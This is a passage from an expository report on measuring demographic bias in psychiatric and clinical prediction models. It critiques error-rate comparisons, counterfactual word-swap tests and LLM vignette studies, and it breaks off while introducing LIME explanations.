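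Even much larger datasets can have too few cases in one group to compare error rates. Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, used 755,322 outpatient visits at a Massachusetts health system to predict suicide attempts within 90 days. They used only structured data and left clinical notes to future work. They trained models on visits to either primary care or mental health clinics and tested them in both settings, for a total of four tasks. The primary-care test set, used in two of these tasks, had 3,698 visits by Black patients but only one Black patient with an attempt.

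A true positive rate based on one patient is either 0% or 100%. The simple formula for a confidence interval then gives a width of zero, which wrongly implies that the rate is certain. If the model misses that patient, an exact method gives an interval of 0% to 97.5%. The mental health test set had twelve Black patients with an attempt, so each of them changed the rate by about 8 percentage points.

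Josselyn and colleagues found true positive rates of zero for Black patients in some tasks and called this unfair treatment, though they warned that the numbers were small. Most of their models failed the four-fifths rule, under which one group's rate should be at least 80% of another's. In the two primary-care tasks, the comparison of true positive rates between Black and White patients depends entirely on whether the model correctly identified one person.

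### Training the same model twice

Even with enough patients, the gap in error rates may depend on chance during training. When developers fine-tune a language model, a random seed (a number that starts the computer's random number generator) determines the order of the training texts and the starting values of the newly added weights, so two developers who use the same notes and code but different seeds get different models.

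Amir, van de Meent and Wallace (2021) measured this effect in *On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers*. They trained classifiers with 1,000 pairs of seeds on intensive-care notes from the Boston database to predict death in hospital and identify 25 conditions. Among models whose overall AUCs on validation data (patients set aside for choosing between models) were within 0.01 of the best, the differences between demographic groups varied widely.

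Amir and colleagues tried picking a seed that happened to give a fair model, but found no significant improvement. In most tasks, a model's gap on the validation patients predicted its gap on the test patients poorly or not at all.

Much of the variation came from small groups. The test set for predicting death had 1,860 White patients but only 84 Hispanic and 49 Asian patients. When the researchers cut every group to the size of the smallest, results for White patients became about as unstable as those for minority patients. Varying the seed and having few patients are separate problems, but their effects were hard to distinguish in this study.

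Outside medicine, *Your fairness may vary* (2021) reports results for a model that detects abusive comments. Across different random seeds, the model's balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80 while its fairness gap ranged from 0.11 to 0.30, so a developer who trained it once could have published a gap at either end of that range.

An auditor can allow for variation between seeds by training the model several times and calculating the standard deviation of the gap, σ. The gaps from two single runs then have to differ by more than 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ, to exceed what seeds alone would usually produce. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) uses this rule for speech models. If σ were 0.03 for the gap in true positive rates, a remedy tested in one run would have to reduce the gap by more than 0.08 to count as an improvement. The speech study's estimate of σ came from six runs and is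 accurate only to an order of magnitude, and the number of runs needed changed with the amount of training data. Hospitals would have to estimate σ for their own models.

### Anxiety in children's notes

*A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias* (Ive, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to measure a gap in error rates on mental health notes, find its cause and correct it. The study, from Cincinnati Children's Hospital, trained models to predict which children would be diagnosed with anxiety, with a separate model for each of five ages at diagnosis. Each child with anxiety had a control of the same age and sex, so half the boys and half the girls had the diagnosis. Base rates therefore cannot explain the gap between boys and girls, though they might explain the one in New England.

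The models were weak, with an accuracy of about 61% when guessing would give 50%. Averaged over the five ages, they missed anxiety 9 percentage points more often in girls than in boys, and their accuracy was 4 percentage points lower for girls.

Ive and colleagues give no confidence intervals. If each test set had 1,000 children, which is close to the real sizes, the gap at any one age would be uncertain by 8 or 9 points and the average gap by about 4. The average gap is therefore unlikely to be due only to which children were in the test sets, but among single ages, only the gaps at 5 and 15 are clearly larger than the uncertainty.

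The researchers compared boys' and girls' notes to find the cause. Boys' notes were about 540 words longer on average, and the two sexes' notes shared only part of their vocabulary. The second-to-last column gives the fraction of all distinct words in the notes that appear in both sexes' notes.

| Age | Share of girls | Extra words in boys' notes | Shared vocabulary | Extra misses among girls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
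| 5 | 36% | 696 | 0.44 | 13 points |
| 8 | 40% | 755 | 0.51 | 4 points |
| 10 | 44% | 732 | 0.59 | 8 points |
| 12 | 55% | 505 | 0.74 | 8 points |
| 15 | 69% | 27 | 0.42 | 13 points |

Note length doesn't explain the gap. The gap was as large at age 15 as at age 5, even though boys' and girls' notes were almost equally long at 15. The models also received at most 1,000 tokens per child. At age 5, that text seems to have averaged 729 words for boys and 715 for girls, so most of the difference in length had been cut.

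Vocabulary seems a more promising explanation, because the overlap was lowest at ages 5 and 15, where the gaps were largest, but this may only reflect the numbers of boys and girls, which are most uneven at those ages. A smaller group's notes contain fewer distinct words, which lowers the overlap even when staff write about both sexes in the same way. In the table, ages with more even numbers of boys and girls always have higher overlap.

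The source of the notes may be a better lead. At age 5, girls' notes came mostly from general, developmental and behavioural paediatrics, while boys' notes often came from specialties such as neurology and gastroenterology. The researchers mention this as a possible reason for the differences in content, but they did not test it, for example by comparing boys and girls seen in the same department.

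As a remedy, the researchers deleted the 20% of sentences with the lowest average TF-IDF weights, on the theory that these contained the least information. They also replaced names with labels such as "person1" and gendered pronouns with "they". They then retrained the models on the altered notes and tested them on unaltered ones.

Deleting sentences reduced the average gap from the original 9 points by 2.4 points, or 27%. The published claim of a reduction of "up to 27%" comes from this relative figure. Neutral wording alone widened the gap by 0.8 points, and the two together reduced it by 2.2. *International Team Advances Fairer, More Accurate AI for Children with Anxiety*, a Cincinnati Children's news article about the study's journal publication in March 2026, credits the 27% to the combination of deletion and neutral wording. It also places the largest gap in adolescence, although the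 gap at age 5 was the same size.

The average hides large differences by age. This table gives the results before and after sentence deletion.

| Age | Boys missed | Girls missed | Gap in points | Boys falsely flagged | Girls falsely flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% → 34% | 37% → 36% | 13 → 2 | 61% → 55% | 52% → 49% |
| 8 | 58% → 42% | 62% → 42% | 4 → 0 | 14% → 44% | 17% → 35% |
| 10 | 28% → 27% | 36% → 41% | 8 → 14 | 37% → 41% | 51% → 43% |
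| 12 | 28% → 39% | 36% → 48% | 8 → 9 | 48% → 37% | 36% → 26% |
| 15 | 42% → 36% | 55% → 43% | 13 → 7 | 26% → 44% | 24% → 35% |

The gap between boys and girls narrowed at ages 5, 8 and 15 and widened at 10 and 12. At age 5, it narrowed almost entirely because the new model missed more boys, while detection of girls barely improved. At 8 and 15, the new models caught more children of both sexes, largely because they flagged more children. False alarms rose sharply, especially among boys.

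These changes suggest that deleting sentences altered how readily the models flagged children overall, while the threshold stayed at 0.5. A fairer test would use several random seeds and compare the gaps after resetting the threshold so that the old and new models flagged the same share of children. As a baseline, the researchers deleted 20% of sentences at random, and this alone moved the gap by −3 to +4 points at individual ages. An average reduction of 2.4 points is therefore too small to establish that the method works.

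The results for race are weaker still. On average, the models missed anxiety about 5 points more often in children of other races than in White children, and the researchers report that the combined remedy reduced this gap by 3.4 points. At age 10, however, the models missed anxiety more often in White children before the remedy. If that gap counts as negative, the average gap rises from about 5 points to about 6 with the remedy. The reported improvement appears only when a gap in either direction counts as positive.

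### Groups within groups

Separate audits by race and by sex can find no disparity even when the model performs worse for a group defined by both. Suppose a model catches 80% of cases among White men and Black women but 60% among White women and Black men. If the four groups have equal numbers of cases, the rate is 70% for men, for women, for Black patients and for White patients.

Real models can show clearer patterns at such intersections. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Machine Learning Prediction Models of Suicide Attempts* examined models built on health records from Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. Differences by race alone were inconsistent, but in the outpatient data the models did better for White men than for White or Hispanic women on every measure. The researchers looked at combinations of race and gender only in that dataset, which had 1.2 million patients,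 compared with 7,825 in their psychiatric inpatient dataset.

Few psychiatric departments could do that. If one in ten of the 17 violent periods in the Utrecht example involved women from an ethnic minority, the auditor would have one or two cases. Pooling data from several years or hospitals may be the only way to get a usable estimate, although practice can differ between years and hospitals.

Software can also search for badly served groups that nobody thought to define. Ovalle, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *Auditing Algorithmic Fairness in Machine Learning for Health with Severity-based LOGAN*, sorted intensive-care patients into clusters with similar notes and severity of illness, while looking for clusters where a model's accuracy differed most between two groups. A model that predicted death was 9.1 points less accurate overall for patients with diabetes than for those without, but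 in one cluster the gap was 37.1 points.

The test set had only 309 patients. The accuracies in that cluster were 54.5% and 91.7%, which is what 6 correct out of 11 and 11 correct out of 12 would give. The method also searches for large gaps, so it will find some that are due to chance. Such a cluster is a good reason to test the model on new patients of the same kind, but it is only weak evidence of bias until that test is done.

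Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, uses US census data to show how much of this can be noise. When a correction reduced the gap by race or by sex, some combination of race and sex did worse in 70% of cases. Rerunning the uncorrected model with a different seed and sample produced the same pattern 55% of the time. Tomar excluded groups with fewer than 25 people in the test data, but the worst-off group still often changed between runs.

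### When the race field is empty or wrong

All these comparisons require the hospital to know which group each patient belongs to, and often it doesn't, as in the Toronto aggression audit. Leaving out patients with no recorded race is safe only if they resemble the others. That is doubtful if, for example, staff don't ask about race when a patient is very agitated or speaks another language.

Combining small racial groups into an "other" category can hide a model's error rates for each group. Josselyn and colleagues put Asian, Native American and Pacific Islander patients in the same category as patients of unknown race. In their primary-care test set, patients of unknown race made about 80% of the visits in that category, so its error rates are a poor measure of how the model performs for Asian or Native American patients. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American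 Indian Population* found a similar problem in the earlier validation of a suicide-risk model. The 77,973 patients in that validation included 2,080 of "other race" and none reported as American Indian.

Tomar also tested how missing labels affect the choice between methods of reducing bias. Hiding labels changed the recommended method in 37% of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with every label present changed it in 54%. These results don't show that missing data are harmless, because Tomar hid the labels from the methods but still used them to measure the gaps, which a hospital that never recorded patients' race can't do.

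Errors in recorded race usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose a model falsely flags 10% of Black patients and 5% of White patients. If a fifth of the patients recorded as Black are in fact White, and a twentieth of those recorded as White are Black, the measured rates are 9% and 5.25%, so the gap appears to be 3.75 points instead of 5. This calculation assumes that the recording errors are unrelated to the model's errors. If staff guess a patient's race partly from the same behaviour or social details that affect the score, the measured gap could be too large or too small.

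### When the outcome is wrong

The outcome may also be less reliable for one group, as with the incident forms at Utrecht. *Detecting Pediatric Emergency Service Use for Suicide and Self-Harm*, a study of 3,828 emergency visits, found that diagnosis codes and chief complaints alone detected children's suicide-related visits more accurately in some groups than in others. Adding information from the notes reduced these differences. Josselyn and colleagues identified suicide attempts from diagnosis codes, so they may have missed attempts by Black patients other than the one they counted.

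Uneven recording of self-harm can make a model's measured error rates differ between groups when the true rates are the same. For example, suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, of whom 100 harm themselves. In both groups, the model flags 60 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900, so its true error rates are equal. If the codes record 90% of the self-harm in one group and 60% in the other, the measured false positive rates are 10.5% and 12.1%. The second rate is higher because more of the patients the model correctly flagged have no self-harm code and are counted as false positives.

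The measured true positive rate would stay at 60% in both groups if the missing codes were unrelated to the flags. They probably are related, because a clearly written note helps both the coder and the model. In the extreme case, the 60 coded patients in the poorly recorded group would be the same 60 the model flagged. The model's measured true positive rate in that group would then be 100%, and it would appear to work best for the patients whose self-harm the hospital most often overlooked.

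The gap in Cincinnati also depends on the outcome. A "missed" girl there is one whom the model did not flag but a clinician later diagnosed with anxiety. If clinicians diagnose milder anxiety in girls than in boys, girls' cases would be harder to predict from earlier notes, and the model would miss more of them even if it read both sexes' notes equally well. To check, clinicians could review a random sample of records from each sex without seeing the codes or the model's scores. The sample would have to include children with neither a diagnosis nor a flag, because both the clinicians and the model may have overlooked some cases.

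## Changing demographic words and watching the prediction

In a counterfactual test, the auditor changes only the demographic words in a note, runs the model again and checks whether the prediction changes. Unlike a comparison of error rates, this test doesn't require a reliable hospital record of what happened to each patient, such as whether Mr A. became violent.

### The test on a two-sentence note

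Here is a shortened version of Mr A.'s note:

> Mr A. says he has not slept for four nights. His sister says she found his tablets unopened.

The auditor lists the words that give the patient's gender and pairs each with its opposite: "Mr" with "Ms", "he" with "she", "his" with "her". Swapping them produces a second note:

> Ms A. says she has not slept for four nights. Her sister says she found her tablets unopened.

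Even this swap needs care. A program that exchanged every "he" and "she" would change "Her sister says she found her tablets unopened" to "Her sister says he found her tablets unopened", which introduces an unknown man. In a swap from female to male, "her" can become "his" or "him". In Dutch, "zijn" means both "his" and "to be", so swapping words in the Utrecht notes would require grammatical rules as well as a list of word pairs.

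The auditor then runs both notes through the finished model, without retraining it, and applies the ward's threshold. After doing this for every test note, the auditor calculates the mismatch ratio:

mismatch ratio = pairs with different predictions ÷ all pairs

These are invented scores for four patients, with a threshold of 0.25.

| Patient | Score with male words | Score with female words | Result |
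|---|---|---|---|
| Mr A. | 0.31 | 0.24 | Flagged only as a man |
| Ms B. | 0.41 | 0.62 | Flagged both times |
| Mr C. | 0.08 | 0.09 | Not flagged |
| Ms D. | 0.26 | 0.22 | Flagged only as a man |

Two of the four pairs differ, so the mismatch ratio is 50%. Both mismatches go against men. But the largest change in score was for Ms B., whose pair doesn't count as a mismatch, and on average the female words raised the scores slightly. An auditor should therefore report the direction of the mismatches and the average change in score along with the ratio. A low ratio also doesn't show that a model is accurate, since a model that never flags anyone has a ratio of zero.

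### Four disorders and four embeddings

In *The effects of gender bias in word embeddings on patient phenotyping* (2023), Sogancioglu, Kaya and Salah ran this test on classifiers for four labels: depression, alcohol abuse, substance abuse and other psychiatric disorders. The notes came from the Boston intensive-care database, so they were not psychiatric notes. Physicians and clinical researchers had labelled each note for whether it contained evidence of each condition, so the classifiers had to recognise evidence already in the text rather than predict a future event.

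The researchers compared four pretrained embeddings. Two give each word a fixed list of numbers; one was trained on news articles and the other on biomedical papers. The other two are versions of BERT, one trained on Wikipedia and books and the other trained further on the Boston notes. For each note, the researchers averaged the lists for all its words and gave the average to a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the best boundary between two groups. They trained one classifier for each combination of the four disorders and four embeddings, 16 in total.

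The test sets had between 178 and 211 notes, each paired with a copy that swapped the gender words. The worst result was for alcohol abuse with the general version of BERT, which changed its answer on 30 of 210 pairs, a mismatch ratio of 14% (95% interval about 10% to 19%). With female words, it detected documented alcohol abuse 76% as often as with male words. Its false positive rate also fell, to 38% of the rate with male words.

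A classifier like this can learn to use gender words if the training notes link "he" with the condition, or if the embedding already places "he" closer to words about the condition.

### Measuring bias in the embedding

Direct bias measures the second kind of link. The researchers took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", subtracted one list of numbers from the other in each pair, and used principal component analysis to find the main direction that these differences share. This is the gender direction, g. They then compared it with N words related to depression:

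direct bias = (1 ÷ N) × Σ |cos(w, g)|

Here w is the list of numbers for one word. The cosine is 0 if the word has no component along the gender direction, and 1 or −1 if it lies entirely along it. Suppose three words have cosines of 0.10, −0.06 and 0.02. The direct bias is their average ignoring the signs, which is 0.06. Only the signed cosines show which gender the words lean towards.

All four embeddings had some direct bias for depression. The fixed embedding trained on biomedical papers had more than the one trained on news, and clinical BERT had more than general BERT. The two general embeddings placed depression closer to female words, while the two clinical ones placed it closer to male words, although depression is more common in women. Sogancioglu and colleagues suggest that male pronouns and symptoms may occur together more often in clinical text.

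The size of the direct bias in an embedding did not predict how strongly a classifier responded to gender words. Direct bias depends on which words are on the list used to measure it, and a classifier may rely on other words, so measuring the embedding can't replace testing the finished model.

### Training on original, swapped, neutralised and augmented notes

To separate the two sources, the researchers trained each classifier in four ways and always tested it on the same pairs.

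- **Original:** the training notes as written.
- **Swapped:** male and female words exchanged, so that notes about men say "she". If the training notes cause the bias, its direction should reverse.
- **Neutralised:** gender words removed or replaced with neutral ones, such as "patient" for "he". The classifier can't learn a link between those words and the condition, so any response to them should come from the embedding.
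- **Augmented:** the original and swapped notes together, so that every note appears once with each gender and the same label.

The table gives the mismatch ratios. M means that male words produced more positive predictions, and F that female words did.

| Condition | Embedding | Original | Swapped | Neutralised | Augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | News | 4% F | 5% F | 25% F | 0% |
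| | Biomedical | 1% M | 2% M | 3% M | 0% |
| | General BERT | 0% | 2% F | 2% F | 0% |
| | Clinical BERT | 1% M | 1% F | 7% M | 1% M |
| Other psychiatric disorders | News | 2% F | 4% F | 4% F | 0% |
| | Biomedical | 4% F | 1% F | 3% F | 2% M |
| | General BERT | 1% F | 3% F | 1% F | 0% |
| | Clinical BERT | 5% F | 6% M | 8% F | 1% M |
| Alcohol abuse | News | 8% M | 13% F | 2% F | 0% |
| | Biomedical | 7% M | 1% F | 2% M | 0% |
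| | General BERT | 14% M | 11% F | 3% F | 1% M |
| | Clinical BERT | 7% M | 6% F | 1% M | 0% |
| Substance abuse | News | 3% M | 6% F | 6% F | 0% |
| | Biomedical | 2% M | 1% F | 1% M | 0% |
| | General BERT | 10% M | 11% F | 1% F | 0% |
| | Clinical BERT | 4% M | 3% F | 3% M | 1% M |

The results for alcohol and substance abuse are the clearest. All eight classifiers associated these conditions with male words after training on the original notes and with female words after training on the swapped ones, so the direction of the association came from the training notes. An obvious reason is that half of the 100 men's notes used for training were positive for alcohol abuse, compared with only 10 of the 60 women's notes. The numbers for substance abuse were the same.

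Depression is different because the training notes were balanced, with 90 positive and 90 negative notes for each gender. With the news embedding, female words raised the predictions whichever notes the classifier trained on, which suggests the embedding was the source. The biomedical embedding also shifted predictions in a consistent direction, towards men, but ratios of 1% and 2% are only two to five pairs, so that evidence is weak.

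The 25% is the most surprising number in the table. Removing gender words from the training notes made this classifier respond to them far more, probably because "she" no longer appeared in both positive and negative notes, so the classifier could not learn that the word was irrelevant. Hospitals that neutralise only their training data could make the same mistake. If they also neutralised every new note, the two versions in each pair would be identical, and the mismatch ratio would be zero whether or not the classifier relied on proxies still in the text.

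Sogancioglu and colleagues argue that their neutralised notes no longer contain enough information to infer gender. They trained classifiers to predict gender from those notes but tested them on notes that still contained the gender words. The classifiers' recall, averaged over the two genders, was between 0.32 and 0.37, where guessing gives 0.50. Scores that far below guessing suggest that the classifiers systematically chose the wrong gender, not that they lacked information about it. A proper leakage test would use neutralised notes for both training and testing.

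Augmented training reduced every mismatch ratio to 2% or less, which shows that the classifiers could do the task while hardly relying on the listed words.

### Large language models and altered cases

A large language model can diagnose a written case without the hospital training it, so auditors have mostly tested these models on vignettes, which are short case descriptions written for teaching or research. Pendse et al. took 97 psychiatric training cases based on DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, and changed names, pronouns and descriptions to suggest 39 demographic groups. They tested six general and medical language models between October 2023 and June 2025, and examined the most accurate one, GPT-4o, in more detail.

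GPT-4o gave at least one correct diagnosis in 82.8% of cases, but it also added diagnoses that were not in the answer key in 70.3%. It was more accurate for female patients and less accurate for non-binary ones. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly by race or ethnicity, but GPT-4o diagnosed "cultural bereavement" and antisocial behaviour only in patients of colour. It also used words such as "disruptive" more often for Black men.

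If a diagnosis appears "only for patients of colour", how strongly this suggests bias depends on the counts. If four-fifths of the altered cases described patients of colour and a diagnosis appeared five times, all five would fall among those patients by chance about a third of the time (0.8 to the power of 5). The finding still illustrates how accuracy scores can miss bias, because a model can name the correct diagnosis for everyone and add a stigmatising one for some.

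### An eating-disorder experiment with 1,152 vignettes

McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, report much larger differences. Each of their 1,152 vignettes was a clinical description under a header that gave the patient's gender, race or ethnicity, age group, income level and English proficiency, and whether the patient lived in a city. Half the vignettes described unmistakable anorexia nervosa. In the other half, depression or another eating disorder was also a reasonable diagnosis.

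The researchers asked ten models to give only a single diagnosis. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, DeepSeek's chat and reasoning models, Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B, Mistral 7B and Mistral Large, and Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4. They collected the answers in October 2025, then collected the Claude answers again in February 2026 to correct a setting. The study did not include GPT-5, which was already available, or Google's Gemini.

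The models almost always diagnosed anorexia in the clear cases, whatever the header. In the ambiguous cases, they diagnosed it only 23.6% of the time on average, and the header made a large difference to the diagnosis. The table shows odds ratios with 95% intervals.

| Comparison | Anorexia | Depression |
|---|---|---|
| Black vs White | 0.51 (0.42–0.62) | 6.09 (5.13–7.24) |
| Latine vs White | 0.20 (0.16–0.26) | 9.57 (8.00–11.45) |
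| Asian vs White | 2.88 (2.44–3.42) | 0.50 (0.41–0.61) |
| Female vs male | 0.43 (0.37–0.49) | 0.50 (0.44–0.57) |
| Low vs high income level | 0.61 (0.53–0.70) | 1.41 (1.24–1.59) |
| Limited vs fluent English | 0.82 (0.72–0.94) | 1.22 (1.08–1.39) |
| Young adult vs adolescent | 1.07 (0.91–1.27) | 0.95 (0.81–1.10) |
| Adult vs adolescent | 0.80 (0.67–0.94) | 0.90 (0.77–1.05) |
| Outside vs inside a city | 1.02 (0.89–1.17) | 0.92 (0.81–1.04) |

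All ten models diagnosed depression more often in Black than in White patients. The effect of gender was less consistent, and two of the smaller models diagnosed anorexia more often in women than in men. Age mattered only for anorexia in adults, and living outside a city made no clear difference to either diagnosis.

The models diagnosed depression 2.5 times as often in the Black patients (62%) as in the White patients (24.8%). McCalla and colleagues describe Black patients as "over 6 times more likely" to receive the diagnosis, but that figure is an odds ratio.

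The overall excess of depression diagnoses among Black patients came entirely from women. Among men, Black patients had lower odds of the diagnosis than White patients (odds ratio 0.48). The ten models diagnosed depression in none of their 720 answers about White women but in about half of those about White men. For the overall figures to hold, the rate among Black women must have been above 74%.

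Differences this extreme might be real, but they could also come from the wording of the vignettes. The researchers state that the clinical text was identical within each matched pair, but they calculated the odds ratios from all the ambiguous vignettes together. If the clinical wording differed between pairs in a way that happened to correlate with race and gender, it could have produced part of the effect. The vignettes are public, so another team could check this by comparing the clinical text used for each group.

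It's also unclear which diagnosis was right. The researchers describe the ambiguous cases as mainly consistent with anorexia, but their published example is a teenager with low appetite, social withdrawal and flat affect after a stressful event, who "denies preoccupation with food or weight". Depression seems at least as good a diagnosis. The experiment can therefore show that a header changes the diagnosis, but not which group received the worse one.

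An earlier study of eating disorders found very little effect of gender or sexual orientation on ChatGPT-4's answers. In *Exploring Biases of Large Language Models in the Field of Mental Health*, Schnepper, Roemmel and colleagues (2025) rewrote 30 published cases so that each patient was a man or a woman living with a male or female partner. They gave each version to ChatGPT-4 three times and asked it to fill in two questionnaires on the patient's behalf. Estimated eating-disorder symptoms were almost the same for men and women (5.65 and 5.61). Estimated mental quality of life was slightly lower for men (12.8 against 15.1, p = 0.04), and sexual orientation had no significant effect on either measure. If the study's six tests were independent, at least one p-value below 0.05 would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

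The two studies differ in too many ways to say why their results diverge. One possible reason is that Schnepper and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4 the diagnosis or strong evidence of it, so the patient's gender was less likely to affect its answer. That would fit the later study, where the header also had little effect on clear-cut vignettes.

### When a changed answer is only noise

The support vector machines in the 2023 study always make the same prediction for the same note, so if a prediction changes after a swap, the swapped words caused the change. A language model usually picks each next word at random, weighted by probability, so its answer may change even when the note is the same. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

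Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how often a model's answer changes when the text stays the same. They gave 16 invented general medical cases to a model identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, ten times each, and recorded six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient. Ten runs make 45 pairs of answers for each decision in each case. The two answers differed in 374 of 4,320 pairs, or 8.7%, which the researchers call the instability floor.

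The floor depended heavily on the decision. It was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the model had no criteria. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and the models at both extremes were small, with about 4 billion parameters. An auditor therefore has to measure the floor separately for each model and question.

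In an early trial with four of the cases, changing the patient to a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, changed 6 of 24 decisions. Repeating the original description changed 5 of 24, so the 6 changes are not strong evidence of bias. A rewording of one prompt partly spoiled this trial, so the 5 changes may not all be random, but the comparison shows why an audit also needs to repeat cases without the swap.

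Setting the temperature to 0 reduces disagreement between a model's repeated answers but does not always eliminate it. It removed all disagreement in three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer. A model on a commercial server still gave different answers in 2.3% of pairs. Schnepper and colleagues told ChatGPT in the prompt to set its temperature to 0, but a prompt cannot change that setting.

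Subtracting the floor from the mismatch ratio doesn't give the size of the bias. Suppose a model recommends admission for one patient in 30% of runs when the note says "he" and in 40% when it says "she". With one run of each version, the answers differ if the model admits only the woman (0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28) or only the man (0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18), so the expected mismatch ratio is 0.46. The floor is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for the male version and 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 for the female one, which average 0.45. In general:

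expected mismatch ratio = average floor + (difference in probability)²

A 10-point difference in the chance of admission therefore raises the mismatch ratio by only 1 point. Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that a ratio at or below the floor is not evidence of fairness.

Direction is much more informative. In 100 such cases, the auditor would expect 28 in which only the woman is admitted and 18 in which only the man is. McNemar's test calculates the probability of a split at least this uneven if both outcomes were equally likely. For 28 against 18, the p-value is about 0.18, so 100 cases are too few. With 300 cases, the expected split is 84 against 54 and the p-value is about 0.01. One run of each version is enough for this test, but measuring the effect on a particular patient takes repeated runs of both.

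In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) show how much these measures can differ. They asked five models to rate the urgency of emergency cases built from real hospital records, then swapped the patient's gender and first name in 9,346 of them. The mismatch ratio ranged from 9.9% for GPT-4.1-Nano to 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super. But Nemotron's mismatches were split almost equally between the two directions, while DeepSeek-V3.1 underrated the urgency of the female version about twice as often as the male version. Gemini-3-Flash had a mismatch ratio of 11.7% and a floor of 0.4%, so the swap caused nearly all of its mismatches.

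Random variation in the models' output is unlikely to explain the racial differences in the eating-disorder vignettes. McCalla and colleagues ran 192 vignettes on eight of their models at temperatures of 0 and 0.1, and the diagnoses at the two settings matched 97.5% of the time. Half of those vignettes were clear cases, so disagreement on the ambiguous ones may have been closer to 5%. That is still far smaller than a gap of 37 percentage points between Black and White patients, and random changes would not consistently favour one group.

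### Noise in psychiatric risk scores

In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) tested whether irrelevant facts change a patient's risk score for psychiatric hospitalisation. They invented 50 patients with 15 relevant characteristics each, then added up to 50 irrelevant ones, such as eye colour, favourite season and pet preference, five at a time. Four models scored every version five times under each of four differently worded instructions, a total of 44,000 runs.

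The researchers defined instability as the absolute difference between a patient's average score with the added facts and the average without them. In 10 of the 16 combinations of model and instruction, instability increased significantly as they added more facts, or in 8 after their correction for multiple tests. GPT-4o mini was affected under all four instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was affected under only one. The abstract describes the effect as present "across all models and prompts", which these results don't support.

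They also report that the first five facts had the largest effect, but noise alone would produce that pattern. Instability is zero by definition before anyone adds a fact, and after that, any random difference between two averages counts as instability. If repeated scores for the same patient had a standard deviation of 4 points, two averages of five runs would typically differ by about 2 points even with no facts added. A second set of runs on the unchanged profiles would have measured this noise, but the published results use a single baseline for every comparison.

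The study is still relevant to bias because some of the supposedly irrelevant facts, such as being religious or bilingual, are related to protected attributes. Both could describe Mr A. One model's response listed being bilingual as lowering the risk by 0.5. Other facts on the list, such as relationship status and exercise, may be relevant to a psychiatric admission, so not every change in the score is an error.

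### What a swap leaves out

A swap tests only the words on the list. Sogancioglu and colleagues exchanged pronouns and words such as "man" and "female", but not "husband" or "Mr". If a model infers a patient's gender from his ward or job, the test can't detect the effect, because those details are the same in both versions. The same applies to race, which a model may infer from proxies that remain after redaction. A mismatch ratio of zero therefore means only that swapping the listed words didn't change any predictions.

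Auditors can partly get around this by implying the attribute. *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025) compared ten psychiatric cases in which the patient's race was unstated, implied or stated as African American. According to Young and Matthews, both implied and stated race changed the treatments the models recommended. But a first name that suggests race may also suggest age or social class, which makes the cause of the change harder to identify.

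Some swaps create patients who could not exist. In a note about psychosis after childbirth, changing "she" to "he" produces a man who has just given birth, and the contradiction may affect a model's prediction more than the gender does. Young and Matthews left 22 sex-linked cases out of their paired analysis for this reason. Schnepper and colleagues kept their cases but made the swap more plausible by removing details of menstruation and heights too short to be plausible for a man. They also removed suicidal thoughts and self-harm because of ChatGPT's content rules, which made the cases less typical of psychiatric patients.

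The test also counts every change in prediction when the patient's sex is changed as a mistake, which is right for some tasks but not others. A note either documents alcohol abuse or it doesn't, so a classifier that detects it should give the same answer when "he" becomes "she". But when the task is to predict a future event, sex can be real evidence about risk if the note leaves that risk uncertain. An auditor should agree with clinicians in advance which changes are acceptable, or a model may fail the test for using information that a psychiatrist would also use.

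Vignettes also don't read like real notes. A psychiatrist would rarely begin by writing that a patient "identifies as White and lives in an urban area", and an opening like that draws attention to the attribute the auditor is testing. In real notes, a few words about the patient's background would be scattered through pages of nursing observations, referral letters and earlier admissions, where they might affect the prediction much less. The effect of race or gender might also be larger in real notes, because clinicians' own wording varies with both. A vignette with fixed clinical text excludes that variation.

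## Explaining a prediction made from text

A counterfactual test can show that a violence score depends on "he" or "she", but it covers only the words on the auditor's list. Explanation methods look for any words that affected the prediction. Most give post-hoc explanations, which describe a finished model's predictions, usually with a short list of influential words. *Contextual Semantic Pattern Recognition for Mental Health Monitoring Using ClinicalBERT Transformers* (2026) makes the common claim that these explanations let clinicians check a decision against medical logic and help identify biases in the data.

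People want explanations for different purposes. A nurse who receives an alert about Mr A. wants to know which parts of his note raised the score, so she can compare them with what she knows. If the list starts with "refused", she can discount that word, because he took the tablets an hour later. A developer looks for errors that affect many patients, such as the model responding to the heading of a form used only on the locked ward. An auditor wants to know whether the model treats groups differently and which words are responsible. One patient's list is rarely enough to show this.

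### LIME: deleting words and rerunning the model

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no access to a model's internals. It deletes words at random, runs the model on each altered text and fits a simple formula to the scores. For example, suppose a hypothetical model that predicts violence scores the sentence "He paced and refused medication" at 0.32. Deleting words gives 32 possible versions, counting the original and the empty text. Here are eight of them.

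| Version | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| He paced and refused medication | 0.32 | 1 |
| paced and refused medication | 0.29 | 1/2 |
| He and refused medication | 0.22 | 1/2 |
| He paced refused medication | 0.32 | 1/2 |
| He paced and medication | 0.18 | 1/2 |
| He paced and refused | 0.20 | 1/2 |
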